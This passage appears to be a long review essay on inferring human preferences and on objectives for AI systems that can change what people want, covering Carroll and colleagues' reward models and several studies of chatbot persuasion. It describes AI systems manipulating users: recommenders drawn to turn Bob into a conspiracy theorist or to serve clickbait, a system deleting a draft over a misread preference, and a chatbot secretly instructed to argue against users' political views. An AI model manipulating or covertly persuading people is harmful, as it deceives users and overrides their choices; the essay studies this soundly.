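Even unlimited data on behaviour wouldn't be enough to infer a person's preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes.

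Without assumptions about the planner, her behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward function was. An AI system that tries to serve her can't guard against this by being cautious. Whatever it does, she might have a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

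- She wants nothing, and just follows a fixed rule that produces her behaviour.
- All she wants is to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any of these three explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. For example, it has to specify how much of an MIT student's offer for a keyboard came from her social security number and how much from wanting the keyboard. They argue that this takes a lot of extra information.

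That last step is the weakest part of the argument, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people's brains contain something like goals and methods for pursuing them, a program that models both might be shorter than any other program that produces the same behaviour. Similarly, the laws of physics are complicated but much shorter than a list of everything that happens.

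But this reply doesn't deal with another of their examples, which starts from the sensible explanation and reverses both what the person wants and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes between a woman who loves her children and is fairly good at looking after them, and one who hates them and is very bad at harming them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions more generally whether simplicity is relevant to policy choices at all.

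The same two parts can describe what happened to the economics student:

| | What she wants in September | What she wants in December | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | To put herself first | To put herself first | Her planner stopped holding her back |
| Creation | To share | To put herself first | Her reward function |
| Override | To share | To share | Her planner stopped serving what she wants |

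In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case like the one in the last row. They imagine an AI system that can override a person's behaviour, by means ranging from manipulative adverts to brain surgery. The person's behaviour afterwards fits two theories equally well. One is that she still wants what she always did but no longer acts on it. The other is that she has a single lasting preference, which is for one thing if nobody interferes and another if somebody does.

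One proposal is to call an action an override if it puts a person in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. This definition fits ordinary usage fairly well, but applying it requires already knowing her reward function. It also has no natural baseline, because a system that fails to make her perfectly rational would count as overriding her.

Looking inside the person's head might help. In another appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging by his confidence that he will win. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and finding that out is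 also hard.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set will be enough for an AI system. One proposal is to extract the assumptions from people instead of working them out from first principles. A commenter on the blog post *figuring out what alice wants non human alice* objects that the rules people use to infer each other's preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves.

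Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a system can learn about people's biases from modest assumptions. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. People wouldn't conclude that she likes losing sleep to miss deadlines, but a system with the wrong theory of her mistakes might decide that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

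Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They then trained neural networks to learn the planners of simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence.

Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, a neural network modelled planning so inaccurately that it did worse than an exact model that was slightly wrong about the bias. This limitation of the networks used in 2019 may not apply to better ones, but assumptions are needed whichever network is used.

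Those assumptions are harder to defend when a treatment comes between the observations. If a system assumes that the economics student plans the same way in September and December, it has to conclude that her reward function changed, so it has ruled out revelation before it processes any data. Assuming that she is close to optimal also favours creation, because in story A she was far from optimal in September. A system that assumes her reward function stayed the same has ruled out creation.

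Other information about a person can narrow the possibilities. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. De Font-Reaulx also argues that we can often infer one preference from another, because some preferences rest on others. Someone who gets a flu vaccine probably wants to avoid flu.

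This could help with the student. If she lent out her notes in September because she wanted her friends to pass, and after the course she still wants that but has stopped lending, the course probably changed her beliefs or her planning. This helps less if she no longer wants them to pass, because we would still need to know whether the course created or revealed whatever replaced that wish.

### Identifiability since 2022

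*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of how people state preferences identifiable if unlimited data generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to equivalent behaviour. Identifiability is a property of the preference model, so a better learning algorithm can't make up for a model that lacks it.

Economists have studied the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify what people want, what they believe and how much they care about the future. Researchers usually have to assume some of these to estimate the rest. One team worked out what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs are accurate and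 estimate what they want.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if we know how a person makes decisions and how her actions affect the world, we can identify her reward function from her behaviour only up to a term that depends on her situation. A common solution is to assume that we know the value of one action in every situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero.

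Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still make false predictions. They note that you can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Someone who applied this method to a woman who carries an umbrella on most cloudy days would conclude that she likes carrying umbrellas under clouds, and would expect her to keep doing so even if the city put a roof over her street.

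People's preferences are harder to infer while they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner about whom we know only that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour shows which action she prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. An observer who makes stronger assumptions about how she makes mistakes can estimate the whole reward function.

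An observer who intervenes can sometimes learn more than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but perceives some results wrongly. Suppose she remembers 90% of good meals as good and 30% of bad meals as good. At a restaurant where half the meals are good, she will remember 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them as good. She will therefore behave just like an unbiased customer whose restaurants actually serve good meals at the rates she remembers, and no amount of watching where the two eat will tell them apart.

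Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can test a user for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results about things they already believe are good. The observer arranges a long run of bad meals at the user's favourite restaurant. An unbiased user eventually goes elsewhere, while a biased one keeps coming back. If the user starts out confident enough in the restaurant, a finite number of bad meals can distinguish the two types with any chosen accuracy.

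The test can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the meal example. If the user forgets some good meals but always recognises a bad one, a run of bad meals looks the same to her as to an unbiased customer. When the test does work, it is because the observer has assumed that the user is one of two types. Someone who goes to the restaurant for the view and doesn't much mind what she eats would also keep coming back, and the test would classify her as biased.

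## Which preferences a system should serve when it can change them

If an AI system had a person's exact scores for every action, both before and after it influenced her, the inference problems in the last section would disappear. The system would still need a rule for which scores to act on, because the two sets can disagree.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this generous assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and ask what a system should maximise when its actions can change the reward function of the person it serves.

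### A reward function for every state of mind

In their model, a world state describes the person's surroundings, and a cognitive state describes whatever in the person affects how she scores actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. When the system acts, both kinds of state can change, with probabilities that depend on the action:

P(next world state, next cognitive state | world state, cognitive state, action)

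Each reward function scores everything the system might do, including what it does while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man can object while sober to what a bartender will serve him once he is drunk, then disagree with that objection when he is drunk.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of them, the system can follow it and nobody has to decide which version of the person's preferences to serve.

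The model doesn't distinguish creating a preference from revealing one. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to her in her current state. If that method detects only the preferences the economics student expresses, her reward function changes in both story A and story B, even though her underlying preference changes only in story B.

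### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. He scores each action as follows:

| What the system does | By Bob's original preferences | By his changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

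The original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he comes to enjoy it, while the changed Bob always wants to see it, even if he goes back to disliking it. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's momentary approval, meaning it scores each action by the preferences he has when it acts and adds up the scores. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. Each later one scores +100, because his preferences have changed by then.

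| Steps the system plans for | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system scores higher by changing Bob's preferences, which are just one more thing its actions affect. It doesn't need a goal of spreading conspiracy theories to do so.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change only once and permanently. A system that maximises momentary approval will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score per step would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

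One defense of the system, that Bob is better off because his scores are higher, assumes that 100 points mean the same to him before and after the change. If we divide all the changed Bob's scores by five, they express the same preferences, but influencing him is worthwhile only from the thirteenth step. If we divide them by ten, it is never worthwhile. As with Pettigrew's prospective parent, whether Bob is better off depends on how the two selves' scales compare.

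Another defence is that the original Bob should have objected more strongly. If he knew the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps, he could have scored the first one at −1,000. But the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to outvote him, the original Bob could respond, and so on. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, and some researchers have recommended short horizons for this reason. But a short horizon favors other kinds of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets a high score at once but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it because the damage lowers later scores.

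### A poet who hates being a poet

If the trouble comes from letting Bob's new preferences count, the system could use only the preferences he started with. It would then leave the original Bob alone, but if it first met him when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way and draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every month might not help, since the system would have kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

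Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. A system that maximises his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then score every step at −10.

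Derek's case involves revelation and perhaps creation as well. The encouragement brings out an ambition he already had, and the life it leads to gives him an aversion he may not have had before.

To Carroll and colleagues, it seems wrong to make someone constantly unhappy for a goal he no longer holds. That is plausible, but Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Someone who admires artists who suffer for their work might say that the assistant did what he asked, and that he had already accepted the misery that followed.

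### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, Bob and Derek start with their original preferences, and the system plans at least three steps ahead except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Which preferences score the system's actions | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Influenced | Left alone | It pays to turn people into someone who gives higher scores |
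| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Influenced | Influenced | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Left alone | Influenced | It locks in old preferences and can leave him miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Influenced | It gives no credit for helping him develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Left alone | Left alone | It rules out good influence too, and may leave little except inaction |
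| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Left alone | Influenced | It ignores later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick, and serving that set may still change him |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Left alone | Left alone | It often permits only inaction |

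Under the final reward objective, the best policy for Derek is an odd one that pushes him into poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he evaluates the outcome. For Bob, this objective favours influence even when the system plans only one step ahead, because the changed Bob assigns a reward of 100 to the act that changed him, while the original Bob would have assigned only 10 to being left alone.

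According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at that moment. Standard training on human feedback comes closest to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. If flattery sways readers, it does so before they score the answer. These matches depend on simplifications, and they show what a training method would reward, not how much real systems influence people.

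Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Their definition covers side effects as well as changes that raise the system's score. For example, a system that maximises the randomness of its own actions gains nothing by changing anyone, but if random actions change people, it still counts as having an incentive to influence them. This use of "incentive" is wider than the one in the rest of this discussion, but it makes sense for someone who cares about the effect on Bob and not about why the system had it.

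### Changes that every version of a person accepts

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

expected score of the policy ≥ expected score of inaction, by every reachable reward function

The system must choose, from the policies that pass, one that it couldn't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. A system that follows this rule can influence people, but only in ways that all their possible selves prefer to the system's absence.

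For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, inaction totals 30 under his original preferences, and showing him a single conspiracy theory would lower that to −80. His changed preferences would favor the content, but the rule excludes an action if any set of preferences disfavors it.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as too conservative and predicts that it would often recommend inaction in real situations. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline for comparison, while anything more useful needs the agreement of every self the person might become. The more ways a system has of changing someone, the more of these selves there are, so a very capable assistant could have fewer permitted actions than a simple one. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule may permit only inaction, and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its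 designers should ask whether to build it at all.

The rule can also permit too much. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. By his original preferences, this is an improvement from −1 to 0. His other possible selves want him to drink even more, so they also prefer the change to inaction, and the rule allows it. But Charlie is less content, because he now worries about water and misses his new target, and he scores his own situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

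Any rule of this kind also needs a definition of "doing nothing". A personal trainer can do nothing by staying silent, but a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers, told as help

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. While energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

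These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects, since Diana becomes tired again whenever the trainer does nothing. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana.

If they are right about both, no objective that uses only the model's numbers can be correct. It would receive the same input in both cases and so lead to the same behaviour, which would be wrong for either Bob or Diana. Carroll and colleagues claim that even if each case has a right answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to find it. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, because she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

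This goes further than Paul and Healy's argument, in which the psychologists see only what students express. Here the designer knows how both selves would score every action and still can't tell whether the influence is manipulation or help.

An obvious reply is that the model leaves out something important, which the designer should add. The missing fact might be whether the system revealed a preference or created one. Perhaps Diana wanted to be fit all along but was too tired to act on it, while Bob didn't want conspiracy theories until the system made him want them. The model can't represent that difference because it combines tiredness, beliefs and values in one cognitive state.

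Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they reply that in practice nobody will record everything that matters, especially for a system that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. They also prove that once someone has decided how to score every possible history, an ordinary model with a single fixed reward function can represent that decision. More mathematics therefore won't help until someone has made the decision.

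Knowing that a preference already existed might not be enough either, as with the salesman who gets a recovering alcoholic drunk. The main alternatives each add other information to the scores.

### What the person would want if she knew more

One proposal is to treat changes in preference as learning and to serve a person's informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several versions. In the simplest, the person has fixed preferences that she discovers gradually, and the system serves those. In others, it serves what she would want if her beliefs were accurate or if she had reflected for longer.

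Serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed works well for changes that rest on facts. If Bob came to like conspiracy theories because he believed false claims, a better-informed Bob wouldn't want them, so the system shouldn't steer him toward them. This standard also explains why teaching someone that fluoride prevents cavities isn't manipulation, even though it changes which toothpaste she buys.

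It doesn't help with Derek, who already knows that poetry won't make him happy. The ambitious Derek and the miserable Derek can agree on every fact about a poet's life and still disagree about whether that life is worth living.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases genuine value change, and hold that the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. People's values can drift, or change because of an experience such as having a child. People can also change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art to learn to appreciate it. Pettigrew weights a person's past, present and future selves, which would give the system something to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this treats the person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes her one person.

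A defender could say that Derek learned what being a poet feels like. That may be true, but the same could be said of the students after the vampire's bite. If every new experience counts as information, the later self is always better informed, and this proposal becomes the final reward objective.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to follow norms that suit its role, rather than to satisfy preferences. People expect the same of a doctor or a teacher. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

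They suggest that when a choice is hard and neither option is clearly better, such an assistant would help the person make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life for her. It would give her lasting values priority over a passing request that conflicts with them. It would let her values develop through exploration and reflection, or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It would also refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

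Developers could train for this with methods they already have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI answers usually judge whether those answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, which may differ from what the raters would want for themselves. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a norm, and developers are wrong to call them the preferences that the system should satisfy.

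The numbers are the same for Bob and Diana, but the cases seem different, and a good explanation is that the two systems have different jobs. Part of a personal trainer's job is to push people who would rather stay on the sofa, and a client usually knows this when she signs up. People don't open a news app to have their view of the world replaced.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI assistants because people manage to help each other without a theory of changing selves. For example, most people can tell a good teacher from a cult leader, even though both change what people care about.

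But a norm against manipulation leaves open the original question of which influence is manipulative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms for society to decide. Society's judgement can change too, and widely used AI systems may help change it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could equally describe the shifting preferences of a whole group. If assistants gradually persuaded people that good assistants constantly steer them, a system could follow the current norm perfectly and still reproduce Bob's problem on a larger scale.

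### Preferences about one's own preferences

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request expressed a meta-preference about which of her future wishes should count.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue that any account of ethical preference change has to include meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, people may have racist or sexist instincts that they wish they didn't have, and a system that serves those instincts isn't serving those people well. Franklin and colleagues also identify "preference-change preferences", which concern how a change comes about. Someone might be happy to end up liking opera because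 a friend taught her to listen to it, but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages.

They point out that informed preferences already rely on meta-preferences. To define what a person would want under ideal conditions, we have to say which conditions are ideal, and theorists usually choose calm reflection, full information and plenty of time. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Treating such a person's calm preferences as her true ones overrides her own view.

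Meta-preferences could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, she asked it to overrule the objections she makes when tired. Bob presumably made no such request. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit meta-preferences as a limitation of their model, in which reward functions score the system's actions but not the shift from one reward function to another.

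A system that can change what Bob likes may also be able to change how he feels about having changed. Bob might then be grateful to the system and approve of both its method and the result. We could prevent this by using only the meta-preferences he had at the start, but then he could never legitimately reconsider them, which would repeat the problem of reward lock-in at the level of meta-preferences.

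People's meta-preferences can also be weak, or missing until someone asks. Franklin and colleagues warn in a footnote that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. So if Alice made her rule half-heartedly in January and badly wants a burger in June, the system has to weigh the rule against the desire, but Franklin and colleagues don't say how.

### Legitimate ways to change

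Nora Ammann calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report her work, people's values can change in acceptable and unacceptable ways, and an assistant should avoid both manipulating a person's values and restricting their growth. On this view, whether a preference is new or old wouldn't by itself determine how much weight it deserves.

Judging how a change happened is easier in practice than judging which self is right. Nobody can observe what the economics student really wanted in September, but a company can check its records to see what its system showed her, and it can find out whether that was true and whether she could easily have stopped. These facts help us judge whether the influence was legitimate, even if nobody ever learns whether it created her preference or revealed it.

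Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say which influence is legitimate, and they designed the ParetoUD rule partly to avoid the question. Clear cases, such as lying and honest teaching, don't settle the common ones. Repeated encouragement from a tireless system might lead Diana to love running, or a lonely man to prefer his AI companion to his friends. The method could be identical, with no lies or threats in either case. Anyone who approves of the first change and objects to the second is probably judging the result as well as the method, which a purely procedural test can't do.

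### Limits on the whole path

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how a person's preferences develop. They argue that a system that interacts with people will inevitably influence what those people want, so designers should limit that influence rather than try to eliminate it.

Their model keeps a person's beliefs separate from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't. It also divides her preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. And it separates what the system does from how designers present it, since a layout or a default can influence people too. The system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's wellbeing over time, subject to five requirements:

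- Her layers of preference shouldn't come into lasting conflict.
- At the end, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Together, these requirements handle some cases better than any of the eight objectives does. If conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, the fourth requirement rules them out even if he ends up grateful. Nudging Diana doesn't mislead her, so it could pass.

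The second requirement is the weakest because the system may have shaped the person who gives the final endorsement, just as the bite shaped the students who approved of it. The other requirements are needed for the cases it misses. For example, a feed could gradually train a woman to enjoy only very short videos without telling her anything false, and she may be quite content at the end. Ruling out such a feed depends mostly on the third requirement.

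To apply it, a designer compares the average preferences expected under the system with those expected under the baseline, and adds up the gaps over time. Suppose the woman's taste for short videos would have stayed at 2 out of 10 under the baseline, but the feed is expected to raise it to 3, 4, 5 and 6 over four weeks. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the total is 10. The feed is acceptable if the designer's budget is 12 and unacceptable if it is 8, and the theory does not specify which budget is right.

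The formula also has two gaps. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit that is supposed to control how fast preferences move, but as written it only caps the distance from the baseline in any one week. An overnight jump from 2 to 6 would satisfy a cap of 4, as would a gradual rise. And because the formula compares averages, opposite changes can cancel out. If a feed is equally likely to push someone's politics four points left or four points right, the measured influence is zero and the feed passes. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix the second problem but would require much more data.

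Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the choice of baseline matters. They suggest comparing a tutoring system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also accept that staying close to what would have happened anyway is a poor standard for someone whose life is heading towards addiction or violence, since she may need a large change. They present the five requirements as one possible set and leave the baseline, the budgets and the measurements open.

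They also propose that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A currency converter doesn't need a theory of how its users' values develop, but a companion that someone talks to every evening for years might. To apply this, a developer would have to measure how much a system changes the people who use it.

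## Evidence from AI systems that learn from people they affect

Carroll and colleagues assume in their example that Bob's system can change his preferences. To find out whether real systems do this, researchers first need to know how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to influence them.

### Answers that move without persuasion

In the study for *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people gave an answer different from their usual one about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

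Carelessness could explain this. A woman whose ranking is fixed but who misreads one pair in ten will depart from her usual answer about 10% of the time in every session. So the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions. The predictions matched less often when the sessions were further apart. Random slips alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because they would cause as much disagreement between sessions a day apart as between sessions a week apart. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was weak (−0.12), so most of the disagreement had little to do with time.

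The changes made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on a person's own answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. That comparison is partly circular because the researchers had sorted people by consistency, and inconsistent people are harder to predict whatever the reason. In three of four tests, the network's errors for the least stable group grew as more time passed after training, which is stronger evidence.

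The most stable participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have got tired or worked out what mattered most to them. The researchers say choices alone can't show which, and call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices. Their study found a modest shift, but it can't show whether the repeated questions created preferences or helped people find them. The shift also shows why a trial of AI persuasion needs a control group that answers the same questions equally often.

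### Two choices or a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what you want. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and then choose from 13 new pairs. They gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 either a person's first choices or that person's instructions, and asked it to predict the later choices.

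| What the model received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if the choices came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to produce the kind of inconsistency that Savage found in himself. The fourth row suggests that the instructions did worse because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When one agent did better than the other, people picked the better one 56% of the time, which is not clearly above chance.

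The choices revealed preferences in the economists' sense, in that they informed an observer. It is less clear whether choosing uncovered those preferences or formed them, because everyone chose before writing and finished in one sitting, which averaged 27 minutes. A woman with no view about risk might take the safer lottery first for no particular reason and then stick with safe ones, much as the MIT students' arbitrary first answers shaped their later prices. Her first choices would predict her later ones as well as if she had always been cautious. *Constructive Alignment* goes further and treats any attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in forming it.

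Alós-Ferrer and Granic found that a first choice between lotteries had no effect on later ones, which is some evidence against that reading. But the first choices in their study were obvious, and in Ellis and Huang's experiment the hard choices were the informative ones. Retesting people after a few weeks would help a little. If the early choices no longer predicted anything, people had probably made up a rule just for that day. If they still did, people might have had the preference all along, or they might have kept the one they formed.

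### Conversations meant to persuade

Trials of persuasion can show a shift more clearly, because researchers randomly assign who talks to the persuasive chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in Britain spent an average of nine minutes discussing political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted their views 41% more than a written message from the same model did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

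*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,888 participants in which Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each talked to people about donating to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the paper's other studies, the AI's effect on attitudes was still detectable at follow-up, but the human persuaders' effect was not.

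Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, make a bolder claim on much thinner evidence. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven people came back after 14 to 16 days. The chatbot had argued for leniency in some scenarios with all of them, and for strictness in others with 26 of them.

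| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result hard to interpret. If someone carelessly rates an act 3, her next rating of it will probably be higher even if nobody talks to her, and a careless 8 will probably be followed by a lower rating. These changes would mostly cancel out in the neutral scenarios, where ratings averaged near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but it would have been safer to choose the chatbot's direction at random. The conversations also had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, which is evidence against a general change in their moral values.

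#### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the trials above, the researchers chose the subject of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot with most of the features of commercial ones, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group got a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation.

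| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about a basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| When the researchers measured the effect | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

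The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the study had found no effect. One reason is that a basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot and added economic news to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group never saw a basic income mentioned.

Rarity explains only part of the difference. Assigning people to the covert version raised the share who heard at least one intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings, but the effect on them was no larger.

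The comparison is less even than it looks, because the open conversation's effect had no time to fade (last row of the table). The effect per person reached was 0.14 among people who had an opening to discuss a basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.09 when the researchers widened the window to a week. Recent openings weren't randomly assigned, so this is only a hint that the effect wears off. The researchers also ran a smaller trial during the first four weeks, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that praised social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

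The researchers chose a basic income partly because few Americans have settled views about it. So people whose views changed may have formed an opinion without giving up anything they cared about. They may also have learned something. A voter who has always wanted less poverty, and now hears that a basic income might reduce it, has changed her mind about a policy, just as the buyer of fluoride toothpaste changed her mind about a brand. The figures in the table cannot distinguish her from a voter who has come to care more about poverty.

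### Writing with an opinionated assistant

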